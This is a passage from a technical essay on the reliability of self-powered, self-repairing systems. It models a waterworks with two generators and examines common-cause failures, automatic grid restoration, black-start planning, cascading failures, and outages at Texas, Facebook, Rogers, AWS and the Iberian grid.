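The calculations so far assume that the generators fail independently. Now suppose coverage is perfect, but 5% of each unit's failures have causes that stop both units, such as contaminated fuel in a common tank. Each unit still fails at a rate of 0.001 per hour, but shared failures account for 0.00005 of that rate and take the supply directly from "both working" to "supply lost". The mean time to failure drops to about 14,800 hours.

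Having 5% of failures shared between the generators is less damaging than 95% coverage, because a bad fuel delivery is a single event, whereas the controller can make a mistake each time either unit fails. Faster repair again does little, because shared events alone occur once in 20,000 hours on average, and neither faster repair nor a third generator on the same tank can raise the mean time to failure above that. Separate tanks might. If they cut the shared portion from 5% to 1%, the mean time to failure would rise to about 34,400 hours with no change in repair speed.

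The fraction of failures that affect both units is usually the least certain number in the calculation. At 5%, the waterworks could expect about one shared failure every two years, and if the first few years passed without one, the owner still couldn't tell whether the fraction was 5% or 1%. Engineers have to look for the causes directly by tracing what the two units have in common, such as fuel, cooling water, control software, or a technician who services both on the same afternoon.

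### Repairs that do harm

Maintenance can also cause failures. If a crew repairing one generator has a 1% chance of accidentally stopping the other, the waterworks' mean time to failure with perfect coverage halves, from 51,500 hours to 25,750, because the crew's mistakes add as much risk as a second breakdown does.

Maintenance crews can introduce faults into the equipment they work on. ReliabilityFirst, which oversees grid reliability across part of the eastern United States, describes protection equipment left with open test switches, wiring errors or settings entered in the wrong relay after maintenance or construction. In 2024 one such error stopped a protective device from disconnecting a generator on a 345-kilovolt system during a fault, which could have damaged the generator. These errors can stay hidden until the equipment has to act. Microsoft found indirect evidence of the same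 problem when it sealed a data centre in a steel vessel and left it on the seabed for two years. In 2020 the company reported that the servers had failed at one-eighth the rate of a comparable group on land. Its engineers suspected that the dry nitrogen atmosphere and the absence of people knocking into components were responsible, but the trial did not separate the two effects.

A typical mistake of automatic repair is to restore power before anyone knows why it went off. ReliabilityFirst warns that people under pressure to get equipment back into service also re-energise it without a thorough diagnosis, and the same misoperation happens again. A recloser is designed to re-energise a line without a diagnosis, and if the fault is still there, each attempt sends more fault current through the damaged line. Some newer devices reduce the harm by first testing the line with a brief pulse of current.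 Duquesne Light's *2026 Summer Readiness Overview Report* (2026) says this method damages circuits less than traditional reclosing, which makes repairs faster.

Dugan and Trivedi found that the same problem can arise inside a computer. Assuming a component's error was temporary and trying to recover it can make the whole system less reliable than removing the component immediately. The waterworks controller should therefore disconnect a failed generator and let the other take the load before trying to restart it, so that a failed restart can't disturb the pumps.

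Automatic repair should not always restore power. In December 2025, the utility Xcel Energy deliberately cut power to nearly 50,000 people in Colorado because it feared that high winds would bring down lines and start fires (Mulligan, *The power grid is breaking. Can it fix itself?*). A restoration scheme that treated the shutdown as a fault and fed the lines from a neighbouring circuit would bring back the fire risk.

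#### Acting on a prediction

Predictive maintenance, in which software flags equipment that seems likely to fail, can also cause harm by prompting work on healthy equipment. Suppose a utility has 10,000 transformers, of which 100 will fail within the year. If a predictor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will flag 495 healthy transformers along with the 90 that would fail.

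| | Will fail | Will not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The crews open 585 transformers, but only 90 of them, about 15%, need the work. We assume that the work prevents a failure unless the crew damages the transformer, and that a damaged transformer fails within the year. If crews damage 5% of the transformers they open, they cause about 29 failures. Adding the 10 failures among transformers they didn't open gives 39 in the year instead of 100, so the programme is still well worth having. If they damage more than about 15%, the programme causes more failures than it prevents.

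That limit is much stricter when failures are rarer. If only 10 of the 10,000 transformers were going to fail, the same predictor would send crews to about 509 of them to prevent nine failures. If the crews damaged more than 1.8% of the transformers they worked on, they would cause more failures than they prevented. More reliable equipment therefore requires a more accurate predictor to justify acting on its predictions.

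A harmless second check would change the result more than a slightly better predictor. If the utility first tested an oil sample from each of the 585 flagged transformers, and the test cleared nine in ten of the false alarms without missing a real one, crews would open about 140. The damage rate at which the programme stops being worthwhile would rise from 15% to about 65%. Such a check matters for any proposal to let software order maintenance without review, because the software's owner may count the 90 correct predictions while someone else pays for the damage to the other 495 transformers.

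### What automatic restoration has achieved

Automatic isolation schemes on power lines provide the best field record of self-repair, although they only reroute power around a fault and do not fix the damage. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014), an early evaluation, covers 266 operations at five utilities between April 2013 and March 2014. It compares what happened with estimates of what would have happened without the equipment.

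In the headline result, 270,000 fewer customers lost power for more than five minutes, and interruptions fell by 38 million minutes. The tables that break results down by type of outage show smaller reductions, totaling about 208,000 customers and 18 million minutes. The department's percentages match those tables, with 45% fewer customers interrupted and 51% fewer minutes of interruption. About half the lost time remained, largely because customers on a damaged section still had to wait for a crew.

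The evaluation also compared fully automatic switching with switching that a control-room operator had to approve.

| | Fewer customers interrupted | Fewer minutes of interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic | 55% | 53% |
| Operator approves | 35% | 47% |

The first column understates how well the operators did. The industry counts an interruption as sustained only once it reaches five minutes. Automatic switching usually took less than a minute, while switching that an operator had to approve usually took five minutes or more. The column therefore doesn't count it as an improvement when an operator restored power in six minutes, even if that spared customers a wait of an hour or more. Measured in minutes, the difference was only six percentage points, and even that may not be due to the operators, because the utilities being compared had different lines.

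More recent results come from the companies themselves. *Self-Healing Networks Improve Reliability for More Than 500,000 Customers* (Hooks, 2026) reports that Entergy, a utility in the southern United States, had 293 automatic restorations in 2025, which avoided 188,792 interruptions and 24.3 million minutes without power. In 2024 it had 248, which avoided 167,569 interruptions and 13.4 million minutes. During a winter storm in January 2026, 19 transfers avoided more than 12,000 interruptions.

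Between 2024 and 2025 the number of restorations rose by 18% and the minutes avoided by 81%, a difference that better switching is unlikely to explain. The minutes avoided are roughly the number of customers transferred multiplied by how long they would otherwise have waited, so automation looks more effective in a year when repairs are slow. The same effect appears in Florida. According to T&D World's *Duke Energy’s Smart, Self-Healing Technology Avoids More Than 280,000 Extended Power Outages*, automatic rerouting saved Duke Energy's customers there more than 300,000 hours of outages in 2025. In 2024 it saved them 3.3 million hours during Hurricane Milton alone.

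Neither company reports how often its equipment should have restored power but failed to, so coverage can't be calculated. A scheme that worked 293 times might have been needed 300 times or 600. Brian Deaver of the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit, says in T&D World's *Real-Time Grid Automation Vs. Power Interruptions* (2026) that there are also no standard performance tests for these systems, though his institute is developing some. He adds that faults have become much harder to isolate because solar panels and batteries now feed power into lines that once had a single source. A site that generates its own electricity has this difficulty from the start.

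Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead, because the weather varies from year to year. T&D World's *PPL Electric Utility Reaps Smart Rewards* describes a pilot in which the average number of interruptions per customer fell by 58% in the year to September 2013. But the weather had been worse in the year before the equipment was installed, and the utility expected a lasting improvement of only 25% over five years.

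Even so, the investment often looks worthwhile. Pacific Gas & Electric spent $194 million equipping about 30% of its circuits, and T&D World reports an estimated benefit of $828.8 million. Nexant's *ICE Calculator Case Study Details* (2015) put the yearly cost in Chattanooga, Tennessee, at $5.6 million and the yearly benefit at $26.8 million, a figure that excludes severe weather. Both benefits are estimates of what outages would have cost customers, so they are less certain than the costs.

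The equipment itself also needs maintenance. The Department of Energy lists battery failures among the equipment's most common problems, and the utility NSTAR found places where its switches had no radio coverage. The utilities concluded that the communication network has to be more resilient than the power lines, because it must keep working when the lines fail. Standard designs also needed adapting. Southern Company's suppliers offered two or three templates for its lines, but the company needed 20.

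### Robots and the repairs that still need people

Rerouting power does not repair the broken part. National Grid's upstate New York utility recorded 16,266 interruptions outside major storms in 2025. Trees caused 38% of them, failed equipment 26%, accidents 16% and operating errors 0.3% (52 interruptions), according to NMPC's *Annual Electric Reliability Report for 2025* (2026). On local lines like these, a controller that never made an operating mistake would prevent very few interruptions, and most of the repair work would still be outdoors.

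Robots have taken over more inspection than repair. Drones now share power line inspection with crews and helicopters. Barchart's *80% of customer rate increases over the past 5 years fund reliability* reports that the three together covered 26,069 miles of line for the Michigan utility Consumers Energy in 2025. Hydro-Québec's LineScout, which an operator steers from a distance, rolls along live transmission lines to inspect them and can also tighten bolts and make temporary repairs to broken strands. In data centres, robots do well where engineers designed the equipment around them, as in a tape library, where an arm moves standard cartridges between shelves and drives. Technicians still do most of the work of replacing failed parts in ordinary server racks, which means reaching past cables and neighbouring machines.

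The number of miles a robot inspects or jobs it attempts is a poor measure of how much it improves reliability. To include a robot in the two-unit model, an owner would need to know how long its repairs take, how often they hold and how often it damages something nearby. A robot that halved the repair time but stopped the healthy generator in 1% of its repairs would leave the waterworks with about 33,800 hours between losses, compared with 51,500 for a slower crew that never stopped the healthy generator.

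People still set poles, restring fallen wires, clear trees, replace transformers, rebuild generators and change the batteries in the automatic switches. Consumers Energy installed 32,173 poles in 2025. The repair rate at the waterworks therefore depends on whether the road is open, the part is in stock and a trained crew is free, and a regional storm can affect all three at once. If repairs took 100 hours instead of 10, the mean time to failure would be 6,500 hours, even with perfect coverage.

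## When energy, repair and control depend on each other

The two-unit model stops when the waterworks loses its supply. To estimate how long the outage then lasts, an engineer would normally use the repair rate that crews achieve while the other generator is running, which gives an average of ten hours until one works. With both generators down, however, the hoist, test instruments and lights have no power. The crew can't repair a generator without electricity, the generators can't start without a command from the controller, and the controller can't run without electricity. If the controller is damaged, it also can't recover without the repair equipment.

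Functions are circularly dependent when they need each other to start or recover. This is easy to miss in normal operation. A running generator, for example, powers both its own fuel pump and the controller that started it, so an owner can run the plant for years without learning that it cannot restart after a full shutdown.

Energy, repair and control can depend on each other in any plant, but a plant that powers and repairs itself is especially vulnerable because it gets so little of what it needs from outside. When an ordinary waterworks loses mains power, the utility's crew arrives with its own truck, tools and radio. If a self-sufficient waterworks fails completely, it stays down until someone brings power from elsewhere, and the ten-hour average no longer applies.

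### Finding and breaking the loops

Engineers can find most loops on paper. They write down everything each function needs to start, which is often more than it needs to keep running. They also list what would still be available after a complete shutdown, such as charged batteries, fuel in the tank and people with keys. They tick every function whose needs are all on that list, add those functions to the list, and repeat until there are no new ticks. Any function still without a tick is in a loop or depends on one.

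| Function | What it needs in order to start | What would break the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Electricity | A battery reserved for recovery |
| Fuel supply | An electric pump | A small tank above the generator |
| Generator | Fuel and a command from the controller | The tank, and a start button that bypasses the controller |
| Repair equipment | Electricity and the controller's diagnosis | The recovery battery and a printed fault-finding guide |
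| Calling the crew | A radio mast powered by the works | A phone on another network |
| Entering the site | An electric gate | A mechanical key |

All six functions get a tick if the sources in the last column are counted, and none does otherwise. But each source has to be independent of the works for as long as the restart takes. A phone on another company's network is no help if that company's local mast also takes its power from the works, and two batteries that share a faulty charger may both be flat.

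The paper exercise covers only the needs that someone thought to write down. Engineers may forget that the controller checks a licence over the internet when it starts, or that the crew's laptops need a login server in the same building. The last step is therefore to shut down the whole works and start it again using only the sources on the list. Staff should do this with the storage tank full and a hired generator standing by. They also need to disconnect the small batteries inside the network equipment, which could otherwise hide a loop for the first hour or two.

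### How grids restart from a total shutdown

Large power stations have the same weakness. Texas Public Radio's *If The Texas Power Grid Had Gone Down* (2021) explains that a station's sensors, its machinery and even the generator need power before the station can produce any. Grid operators therefore plan for black start, which means restarting a power system without outside electricity after a total shutdown.

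The process begins with a few generators that can start alone, typically from a battery or a small diesel engine. *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023), a joint study by NERC and the US energy regulator FERC, describes the next step. Operators isolate a route through the transmission network, called a cranking path, and send power along it to start another generator. They then reconnect customers in small blocks, so that demand never jumps beyond what the generators can supply. They build several islands of working grid this way before joining them.

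Spain and Portugal had to restart their grids on 28 April 2025, after a collapse that ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, attributed to many interacting factors. Power Peak Digest, a trade publication, reports that Spain had eight islands running by 15:30, about three hours after the blackout began. Portugal's transmission system was back at 00:22 the next day and Spain's at 04:00. Some early restart attempts failed, and certain lines tripped repeatedly. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* adds that some of the units meant for black start did not always work.

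#### How often restarts are tested and fail

NERC's restoration standard requires each black start unit to be tested at least once every three calendar years. Digital Substation's summary of the European report calls for mandatory tests at the same interval and after significant changes to voltage control or protection.

Suppose a starting battery fails without warning once in ten years on average, and staff replace it only when a test reveals the failure. If they tested it every three years, the battery would be dead about 14% of the time. Monthly tests would reduce that to 0.4%. A monthly start while the rest of the plant is running is enough to check the battery, but only a full shutdown would reveal a dependency loop.

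During the February 2021 cold spell, the Texas grid came closest to total blackout shortly before 2 a.m. on the 15th. The official inquiry, FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), found that six of the state's 28 black start units (generators meant to restart the grid after a blackout), counting alternates, were wholly or partly unavailable at about that time. At some point in the storm, 82% of the units had an outage, a reduction in output or a failed start. They were not all out at once, so 82% is not the chance that a restart would have failed. But all 28 used natural gas as their main fuel, so one gas shortage could have disabled many of them together.

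The problem extends beyond Texas. NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025) reports that more than 150 black start units, with a combined capacity of about 19,000 megawatts, had outages during a winter storm in December 2022, and that 119 of them ran on gas. The study recommends considering checks before each winter, and restoration plans that electricity and gas companies write together.

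Some units can also burn oil kept on site. FERC and NERC recommend testing whether these units can start entirely on oil, because starting on gas and then switching to oil doesn't show that a unit can start without gas. Tests at the waterworks should likewise use only the fuel and equipment that would remain after a total failure.

### How long the reserve must last

Suppose both generators have broken down and a battery is powering the controller and the repair equipment. The crew has to get one generator running before the battery runs out. If repair times follow an exponential distribution with an average of ten hours, as in the earlier repair model, the probability of finishing within *R* hours is 1 − e^(−R/10).

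If the battery runs out before the work is finished, work stops until someone delivers a portable generator. If that adds 24 hours, the average outage lasts ten hours plus 24 hours times the probability that the battery runs out.

| Reserve | Repair finishes in time | Average outage | Repair finishes in time if repairs average 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 33% | 26 hours | 4% |
| 24 hours | 91% | 12 hours | 21% |
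| 48 hours | 99% | 10 hours | 38% |

Most interruptions are short, but after a double breakdown a four-hour reserve would fail two times out of three. Extending it to 24 hours would more than halve the average outage. A second day would help much less, unless a storm had closed the road and repairs took far longer than usual. If repairs averaged 100 hours, the works would need about 19 days of reserve to cover 99% of them. The owner would then do better to keep spare parts on site or buy a small generator that staff can refuel than to buy a larger battery.

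These percentages depend on how repair times vary as well as on their average. In an exponential distribution with a ten-hour average, half of all repairs finish within seven hours and one in eleven takes more than a day. If every repair took exactly ten hours, a four-hour reserve would never be enough and a 12-hour reserve always would. The owner should therefore check the plant's own repair records, especially the longest repairs.

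How long the battery lasts also depends on what it has to power. A battery that can supply two kilowatts for four hours can supply half a kilowatt for 16. If staff can cut demand to half a kilowatt by switching off everything except the controller and the tools they are using, the chance of finishing in time rises from 33% to 80%. Cold reduces the number of hours. One good practice listed in FERC's *Item A-3*, a presentation on the Texas black start study, is to consider how extreme cold affects backup batteries at important substations and on communication routes. The reserve also has to cover more than one attempt to start the generator, since the first may fail, as some did in Spain and Portugal.

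### Four failures in which recovery depended on what had failed

#### Texas, February 2021

In Texas, gas-fired power stations depend on gas wells and processing plants, many of which need electricity themselves. Severe cold started the failure by freezing equipment at both the power stations and the gas facilities. Early on 15 February ERCOT, the grid operator, ordered utilities to cut off customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing, but some of the cuts also took power from gas facilities. NBC DFW reports that this contributed to shutting down some wells, which left less fuel for the power stations.

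The loop made the shortage worse, but the cold was the main cause. Across Texas and neighbouring states, FERC and NERC attributed 44% of the generating units' outages, output reductions and failed starts to freezing and 27% to problems with gas supply. Gas production had also begun to fall about a week before the first power cuts.

Operators had to cut demand to what the remaining power stations could supply. At the worst point, they had nine minutes to raise the grid's frequency before another 17,000 megawatts of generation disconnected, which could have blacked out the entire Texas grid. They disconnected as much as 20,000 megawatts of demand, and the cuts lasted nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people lost power during the storm, and at least 210 died, mostly from causes connected to the outages.

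In April 2022 Texas adopted a map of gas and electricity facilities that depend on each other, according to FERC and NERC's follow-up report, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2022). Such a map helps utilities avoid cutting power to the gas facilities that matter most. The original inquiry warned against protecting too many facilities, because each protected circuit shifts more of the cuts onto other customers.

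#### Facebook, October 2021

When Facebook's network failed on 4 October, engineers needed that same network to reach the equipment they had to fix. During routine maintenance, a command meant to measure spare capacity had disconnected the company's data centres from one another. An auditing tool should have blocked the command, but it had a bug.

A safety feature then made things worse by making Facebook's name servers unreachable, even though they were still working. These servers, which translate web addresses into the numbers that computers use, automatically stop advertising their location when they lose contact with the data centres. According to Facebook (2021), its engineers lost their normal network access and the separate backup route, along with many internal tools that relied on the name servers.

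The company had to send people to the data centres, where security measures slowed them down at the doors and again at the routers, which were hard to modify even by hand. ThousandEyes' *Facebook Outage Analysis* put the outage at more than seven hours. Facebook considered the slower recovery an acceptable tradeoff for better day-to-day security. That may be reasonable for a social network, but a waterworks with a few hours of water in its tank should ensure an authorised crew can always get in quickly.

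#### Rogers, July 2022

Rogers, a Canadian telephone and internet company, had a similar problem nine months later. On 8 July, its staff deleted a filter from some routers' settings while upgrading the network. The routers then sent the core of the network more data than it could process, and it crashed within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, and many could not call the emergency number. The company had rated the upgrade as high risk, but an algorithm lowered the rating after the earlier phases went well, so staff did not have to test this change in a laboratory.

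Rogers engineers managed the routers over a network that ran through the same core. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review, found that staff also relied on Rogers phones and internet connections to talk to one another. The company had to send its sites SIM cards from other operators and send technicians to the affected routers. Staff took about 14 hours to find the cause, partly because they could not access the error logs at first and had made several changes that night. Rogers has since built a separate management network and given its emergency teams phones on other networks.

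Automatic repair software that reached the routers through either company's network would have been cut off along with the engineers. Software installed at each site might have kept working, but it would still have needed a correct diagnosis and permission to change the routers.

#### AWS, October 2025

At Amazon's cloud business, AWS, the automation that maintained the address records was itself at fault. The records belonged to DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. One program writes plans for updating the records, and three copies of a second program, in separate locations, carry them out. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two of those copies interfered with each other on the night of 19 October:

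- one copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but then ran unusually slowly;
- a second copy applied a much newer plan in the meantime;
- the slow copy, relying on its outdated check, replaced the newer plan with its old one;
- the second copy deleted the old plan as part of a routine clean-up, which left the database's regional address empty.

The deletion also left the records in a state that none of the three copies could update, so operators had to correct the records by hand. Having three copies did not help, because they all worked on the same records. The fault had also disabled some of the operators' internal tools, which they had to repair before they could complete the recovery.

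They restored the records in a little over two and a half hours, but AWS needed almost 12 more to recover fully. Part of the delay came from the system that manages its physical servers, which has to renew a kind of lease with each one every few minutes. The leases had been expiring while the database was unreachable. When the database came back, the system tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers limited new requests and restarted selected machines until the queue cleared. The company then disabled the faulty automation worldwide until it could fix the fault.

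The waterworks controller could likewise damage the settings it needs to repair itself. A technician should therefore keep a copy of the last working settings where the controller cannot alter it, and have a way to load it without the controller's help.

#### Restarting too much at once

Restoring service can overload a system that has just recovered. During Facebook's outage, power use at individual data centres dropped by tens of megawatts, and the company brought services back gradually because a sudden return could have damaged its electrical equipment. It had practised for large failures, but never for losing the whole network between its data centres. Rogers limited how quickly phones could reconnect, according to the full version of *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability*, the independent review published by Canada's telecommunications regulator, the CRTC.

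Electric motors can draw several times their normal current while starting. One generator at the waterworks may therefore be able to run all the pumps but not start them all at once. The restart plan needs to specify the order in which equipment restarts, and the test from complete shutdown should include the pumps.

### When self-supply is still worth having

Advocates of self-supply can reply that the outside grid is often the weakest part of the system, and that a plant with its own generators no longer depends on it. How much this independence helps depends on how often the grid fails and how long the plant takes to recover from its own failures.

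With a perfect controller and ten-hour repairs, the waterworks loses its supply about 0.17 times a year. If each loss lasts ten hours, that is 1.7 hours a year without power. With a four-hour reserve and a 24-hour wait for a portable generator, the average loss lasts 26 hours, and the yearly total rises to 4.4 hours. That is more than the US average of about two hours in a year without major events, but less than the 11-hour average in 2024.

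Where the grid is down for two hours a year, self-supply reduces downtime only if the plant's own outages last less than about 12 hours on average. Where the grid is down for 11 hours a year, they could average up to 65 hours, and with Puerto Rico's 36 hours a year, almost nine days. The real limits are shorter, because these figures assume that the controller never makes a mistake and that nothing disables both generators at once.

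Self-supply may also replace one outside dependence with another. During the Texas storm, the city of Denton lost its gas supply and had to cut power to water pumping stations. Generators running on fuel stored on site would protect a waterworks from such a failure until the fuel ran out, but generators burning gas from a pipeline would not.

The Texas grid is a large example of self-supply. In February 2021 it could import only slightly more than 1,000 megawatts from its neighbours, while MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, imported nearly 13,000 megawatts at its peak. MISO and a neighbouring operator, SPP, together cut off at most 3,418 megawatts of demand, compared with 20,000 in Texas. Imports explain only part of that difference, because Texas also lost more generation and the regions east of MISO escaped the worst of the cold. A storm that covered those regions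 too would have left much less power to import.

The benefit of self-supply outweighs the risk of circular dependence where the grid often fails for days, the plant keeps its fuel on site, and staff can start the plant from a full shutdown. The risk is greater where the grid is dependable, the site is unattended, and everything needed for recovery runs on the plant's own electricity. A remote site with no grid connection has to supply itself, and its only protection against a very long outage is the independent sources in its restart plan.

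A town waterworks can usually have both its own generators and a grid connection. If the two failed independently, they would both be down for only a second or two in an average year. But a storm or flood could disable both, and such shared causes would account for nearly all the risk of losing both. Disturbances can also spread from the grid through the connection, so the waterworks needs to be able to disconnect. The switch that reconnects it has to work without the controller; otherwise the pumps will still have no power when the grid is available.

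## How failures spread

Most grid faults that could reach the waterworks end quickly, when protective equipment disconnects the damaged part. A few set off a cascade, in which each failure makes further failures more likely. An owner who connects an autonomous controller to a grid needs to know how the controller would behave during a cascade, and whether it could start or enlarge one.

### How one failure causes another

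Suppose three parallel lines can carry 100 megawatts each. If each carries 60 and one fails, the other two carry 90 each. If each carries 80, the two surviving lines must carry 120 each. When protection disconnects one of them, the last line has to carry all 240 and soon disconnects too. One fault has then cut off everyone the lines supplied, although two of the three lines were undamaged. The N-1 rule would limit the three lines to a combined 200 megawatts.

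An overloaded line usually takes minutes to fail. The wire heats up, expands and sags, and may touch a tree, as happened early in the 2003 North American blackout. Those minutes give an operator or a controller time to act. Cutting demand by 40 megawatts would bring the two surviving lines back to 100 megawatts each.

Voltage problems can develop much faster. Equipment on an alternating-current grid exchanges reactive power with the network. This power sustains electric and magnetic fields but does no net work. Supplying it raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers it. Heavily loaded lines absorb reactive power, so their voltage tends to sag, while lightly loaded lines produce it, so their voltage tends to rise. When voltage sags, many motors draw more current, which loads the lines further. When it rises too far, generators disconnect to prevent damage. If those generators were absorbing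 reactive power, their loss raises the voltage further for the ones that remain.

A fall in frequency can reinforce itself in a similar way, because generators that disconnect when frequency drops too low deepen the power shortage that caused the fall. To limit this, automatic load shedding cuts off blocks of customers as frequency falls past set levels. This works well if a shortage of power is the only problem.

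Protection can also spread a failure by disconnecting healthy equipment. Suppose the three lines carry 60 megawatts each, and a fault on one has a 5% chance of wrongly tripping each of the others. About one fault in ten will then take out at least one healthy line, leaving one line or none to carry the full 180 megawatts. This arrangement would pass the usual N-1 calculation, which assumes that protection removes only the faulty line.

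### What the models predict

Adilson Motter and Ying-Cheng Lai published one of the simplest models of a cascade in 2002. They defined the load on each point in a network as the number of shortest routes that pass through it. Each point can carry its normal load plus a fixed margin. The simulation removes one point, then repeatedly recalculates the routes and removes every overloaded point until nothing else fails. In networks where a few points carry far more than the rest, removing one of the busiest could break up the whole network, although the same network usually survived the loss of a random point.

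Losing one of the three lines adds 50% to the load on each of the other two. A line carrying 60 megawatts has a margin of 67% and can take the extra load, but at 80 megawatts the margin is only 25% and the line would be overloaded. With 11 parallel lines, losing one would add only 10% to the load on each of the others. The model is too crude to predict which line will fail next, because electricity follows every available route at once, not just the shortest. The model also leaves out voltage, frequency and protection.

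Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues (2010) modelled two networks that depend on each other, such as a power grid and the communication network that controls it. Each point works only if its partner in the other network works and it is still connected to the largest surviving part of its own network. A failure can therefore pass back and forth between the two. For random networks with an average of four links per point, a single network keeps a large connected part until it loses about 75% of its points, but two dependent networks collapse after one of them loses about 39%. At that threshold, the share of points still working drops abruptly from nearly a third to almost none.

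This result means that monitoring may show a pair of networks as healthy until shortly before it fails. But the model overstates the danger for a site with its own power supply. It treats every point outside the largest surviving part as failed, although a waterworks with generators could keep running on its own. It also assumes that the communication equipment has no batteries.

Ian Dobson and colleagues ignore the wiring altogether and count failures. In their branching models, each failure causes *r* further failures on average. One initial fault leads to *r* failures in the next round, *r*² in the round after that, and so on. The expected total, including the initial fault, is

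1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*), provided that *r* is less than 1.

If each failure on a power grid directly causes an average of *r* further failures, and *r* is 0.5, each initial fault leads to an average of two failures, including itself. Suppose automation prevents half the initial faults but raises *r* to 0.8, perhaps because it runs the lines closer to their limits or because identical devices react in the same way. Each remaining fault then leads to an average of five failures, so total failures rise by 25%. Halving the initial faults would reduce total failures only if *r* stayed below 0.75.

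| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Initial faults | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Further failures caused by each failure (*r*) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Total failures | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| Cascades of 20 or more failures | about 8 | about 260 |

The last row assumes that the number of failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution with mean *r*. It changes much more than the total does. A grid with ten initial faults a year would go from one large cascade in about 120 years to one in about four years. In the first year or two, though, its owner would probably see only that faults had halved.

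Engineers can estimate *r* from outage records by grouping outages that occur close together and counting how many follow each earlier one. The estimate is an average over ordinary days, but *r* is higher on a heavily loaded grid and can rise as a cascade removes more equipment. A branching model helps an owner compare two arrangements, but it can't show what would fail or where.

### The Iberian blackout

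On 28 April 2025, excessive voltage caused a blackout across continental Spain and Portugal, the first of its kind in Europe. Digital Substation reports that the grid had satisfied the N-1 rule, which requires it to withstand the loss of any single component, in all the transmission operators' joint calculations that morning. According to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2025), the two countries also had enough reserve to cover the sudden loss of 2,000 megawatts. Solar panels were supplying more than half the electricity.

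ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, which covers the panel's earlier findings, describe the sequence of events in the blackout.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08 | Power, voltage and frequency swing back and forth, mainly within Spain and Portugal |
| 12:19 to 12:22 | A slower swing crosses continental Europe |
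| 12:32:57 | A transformer in the Granada region disconnects, removing 355 megawatts of wind and solar generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | The Iberian grid starts to lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:20 to 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to Morocco and then France disconnect |
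| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the Iberian grid collapses |

Complete separation came 27 seconds after the Granada failure. The three large losses in the table total 2,010 megawatts, close to what the reserves could cover, but spare generation could not stop the voltage from rising.

The operators' response to the earlier swings had helped create the problem. They reduced exports to France and connected more lines in southern Spain. This calmed the swings, but it also left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. When voltage dipped during the swings, operators had to disconnect some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. Spanish operators switch these by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

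The generators did too little to control voltage. Many wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When their output fell quickly, so did the amount they absorbed. Conventional power stations were supposed to stay close to a reactive power target at least 75% of the time, but some did not, and they faced no financial consequence. Spain also allowed its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin before generators disconnected.

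Many of the plants' protection settings differed from the rules or did not suit the grid. The Granada transformer disconnected because of high voltage on its lower-voltage side, while the main network beside it was at 417.9 kilovolts, well within the limit. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose for the others. Load shedding then cut off customers as the frequency fell. ENTSO-E found that load shedding could not stop a blackout driven by high voltage, and disconnecting customers tends to raise voltage further by reducing the load on the lines.

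Both sides of the debate about autonomy can use this case. Automatic voltage control would have acted within seconds, while the people switching reactors needed minutes. But the equipment that spread the failure was also automatic. It protected each plant using that plant's own settings, and nobody had made sure that those settings would work together.

According to WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026), the panel could not establish why some generators disconnected, because their owners had no recordings of the fault. Some clocks were also too poorly synchronised to show which event came first. The waterworks should therefore keep a fault recorder with an accurate clock and its own battery. Without one, the waterworks' owner might never learn whether the controller had responded to a disturbance or contributed to it.

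#### The dispute over blame

ENTSO-E's panel did not assign responsibility. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, blamed generators in *The SO presents its report* (2025), saying that one group had disconnected generation incorrectly and another had broken the voltage-control rules. A government committee also pointed to Red Eléctrica's own preparations. The operator had scheduled ten power stations that could regulate voltage, but the number finally connected was the lowest of the year, according to El Español's *La CNMC prepara expedientes sancionadores para los posibles responsables del 'gran apagón'* (2026).

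Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the blackout raised doubts about Spain's reliance on renewable energy and its plan to close nuclear plants, while the government and some experts denied that either was to blame. The panel's findings don't support simply blaming renewables, because how power plants controlled voltage mattered, and some conventional stations also fell short.

Spain's regulator, the CNMC, had opened 35 cases over the 2025 blackout by 24 April 2026, according to El Periódico's *Competencia abre otra batería de expedientes sancionadores por el gran apagón* (2026). A week earlier, González (2026) had put the number at nearly 100 in *Spain's competition watchdog opens nearly 100 sanctioning proceedings over 2025 blackout*. The CNMC says the cases do not by themselves show who caused the blackout, because it had many causes. In December 2026 the regulator was preparing its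 first fines, for minor infringements, and had classed three cases as very serious, including those against Iberdrola and Red Eléctrica's parent company (El Español, *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón*, 2026). A very serious infringement can lead to a fine of up to €60 million (infoLibre, *La CNMC investiga a seis compañías por su implicación en el apagón*).

### How data centres disturbed the grid by protecting themselves

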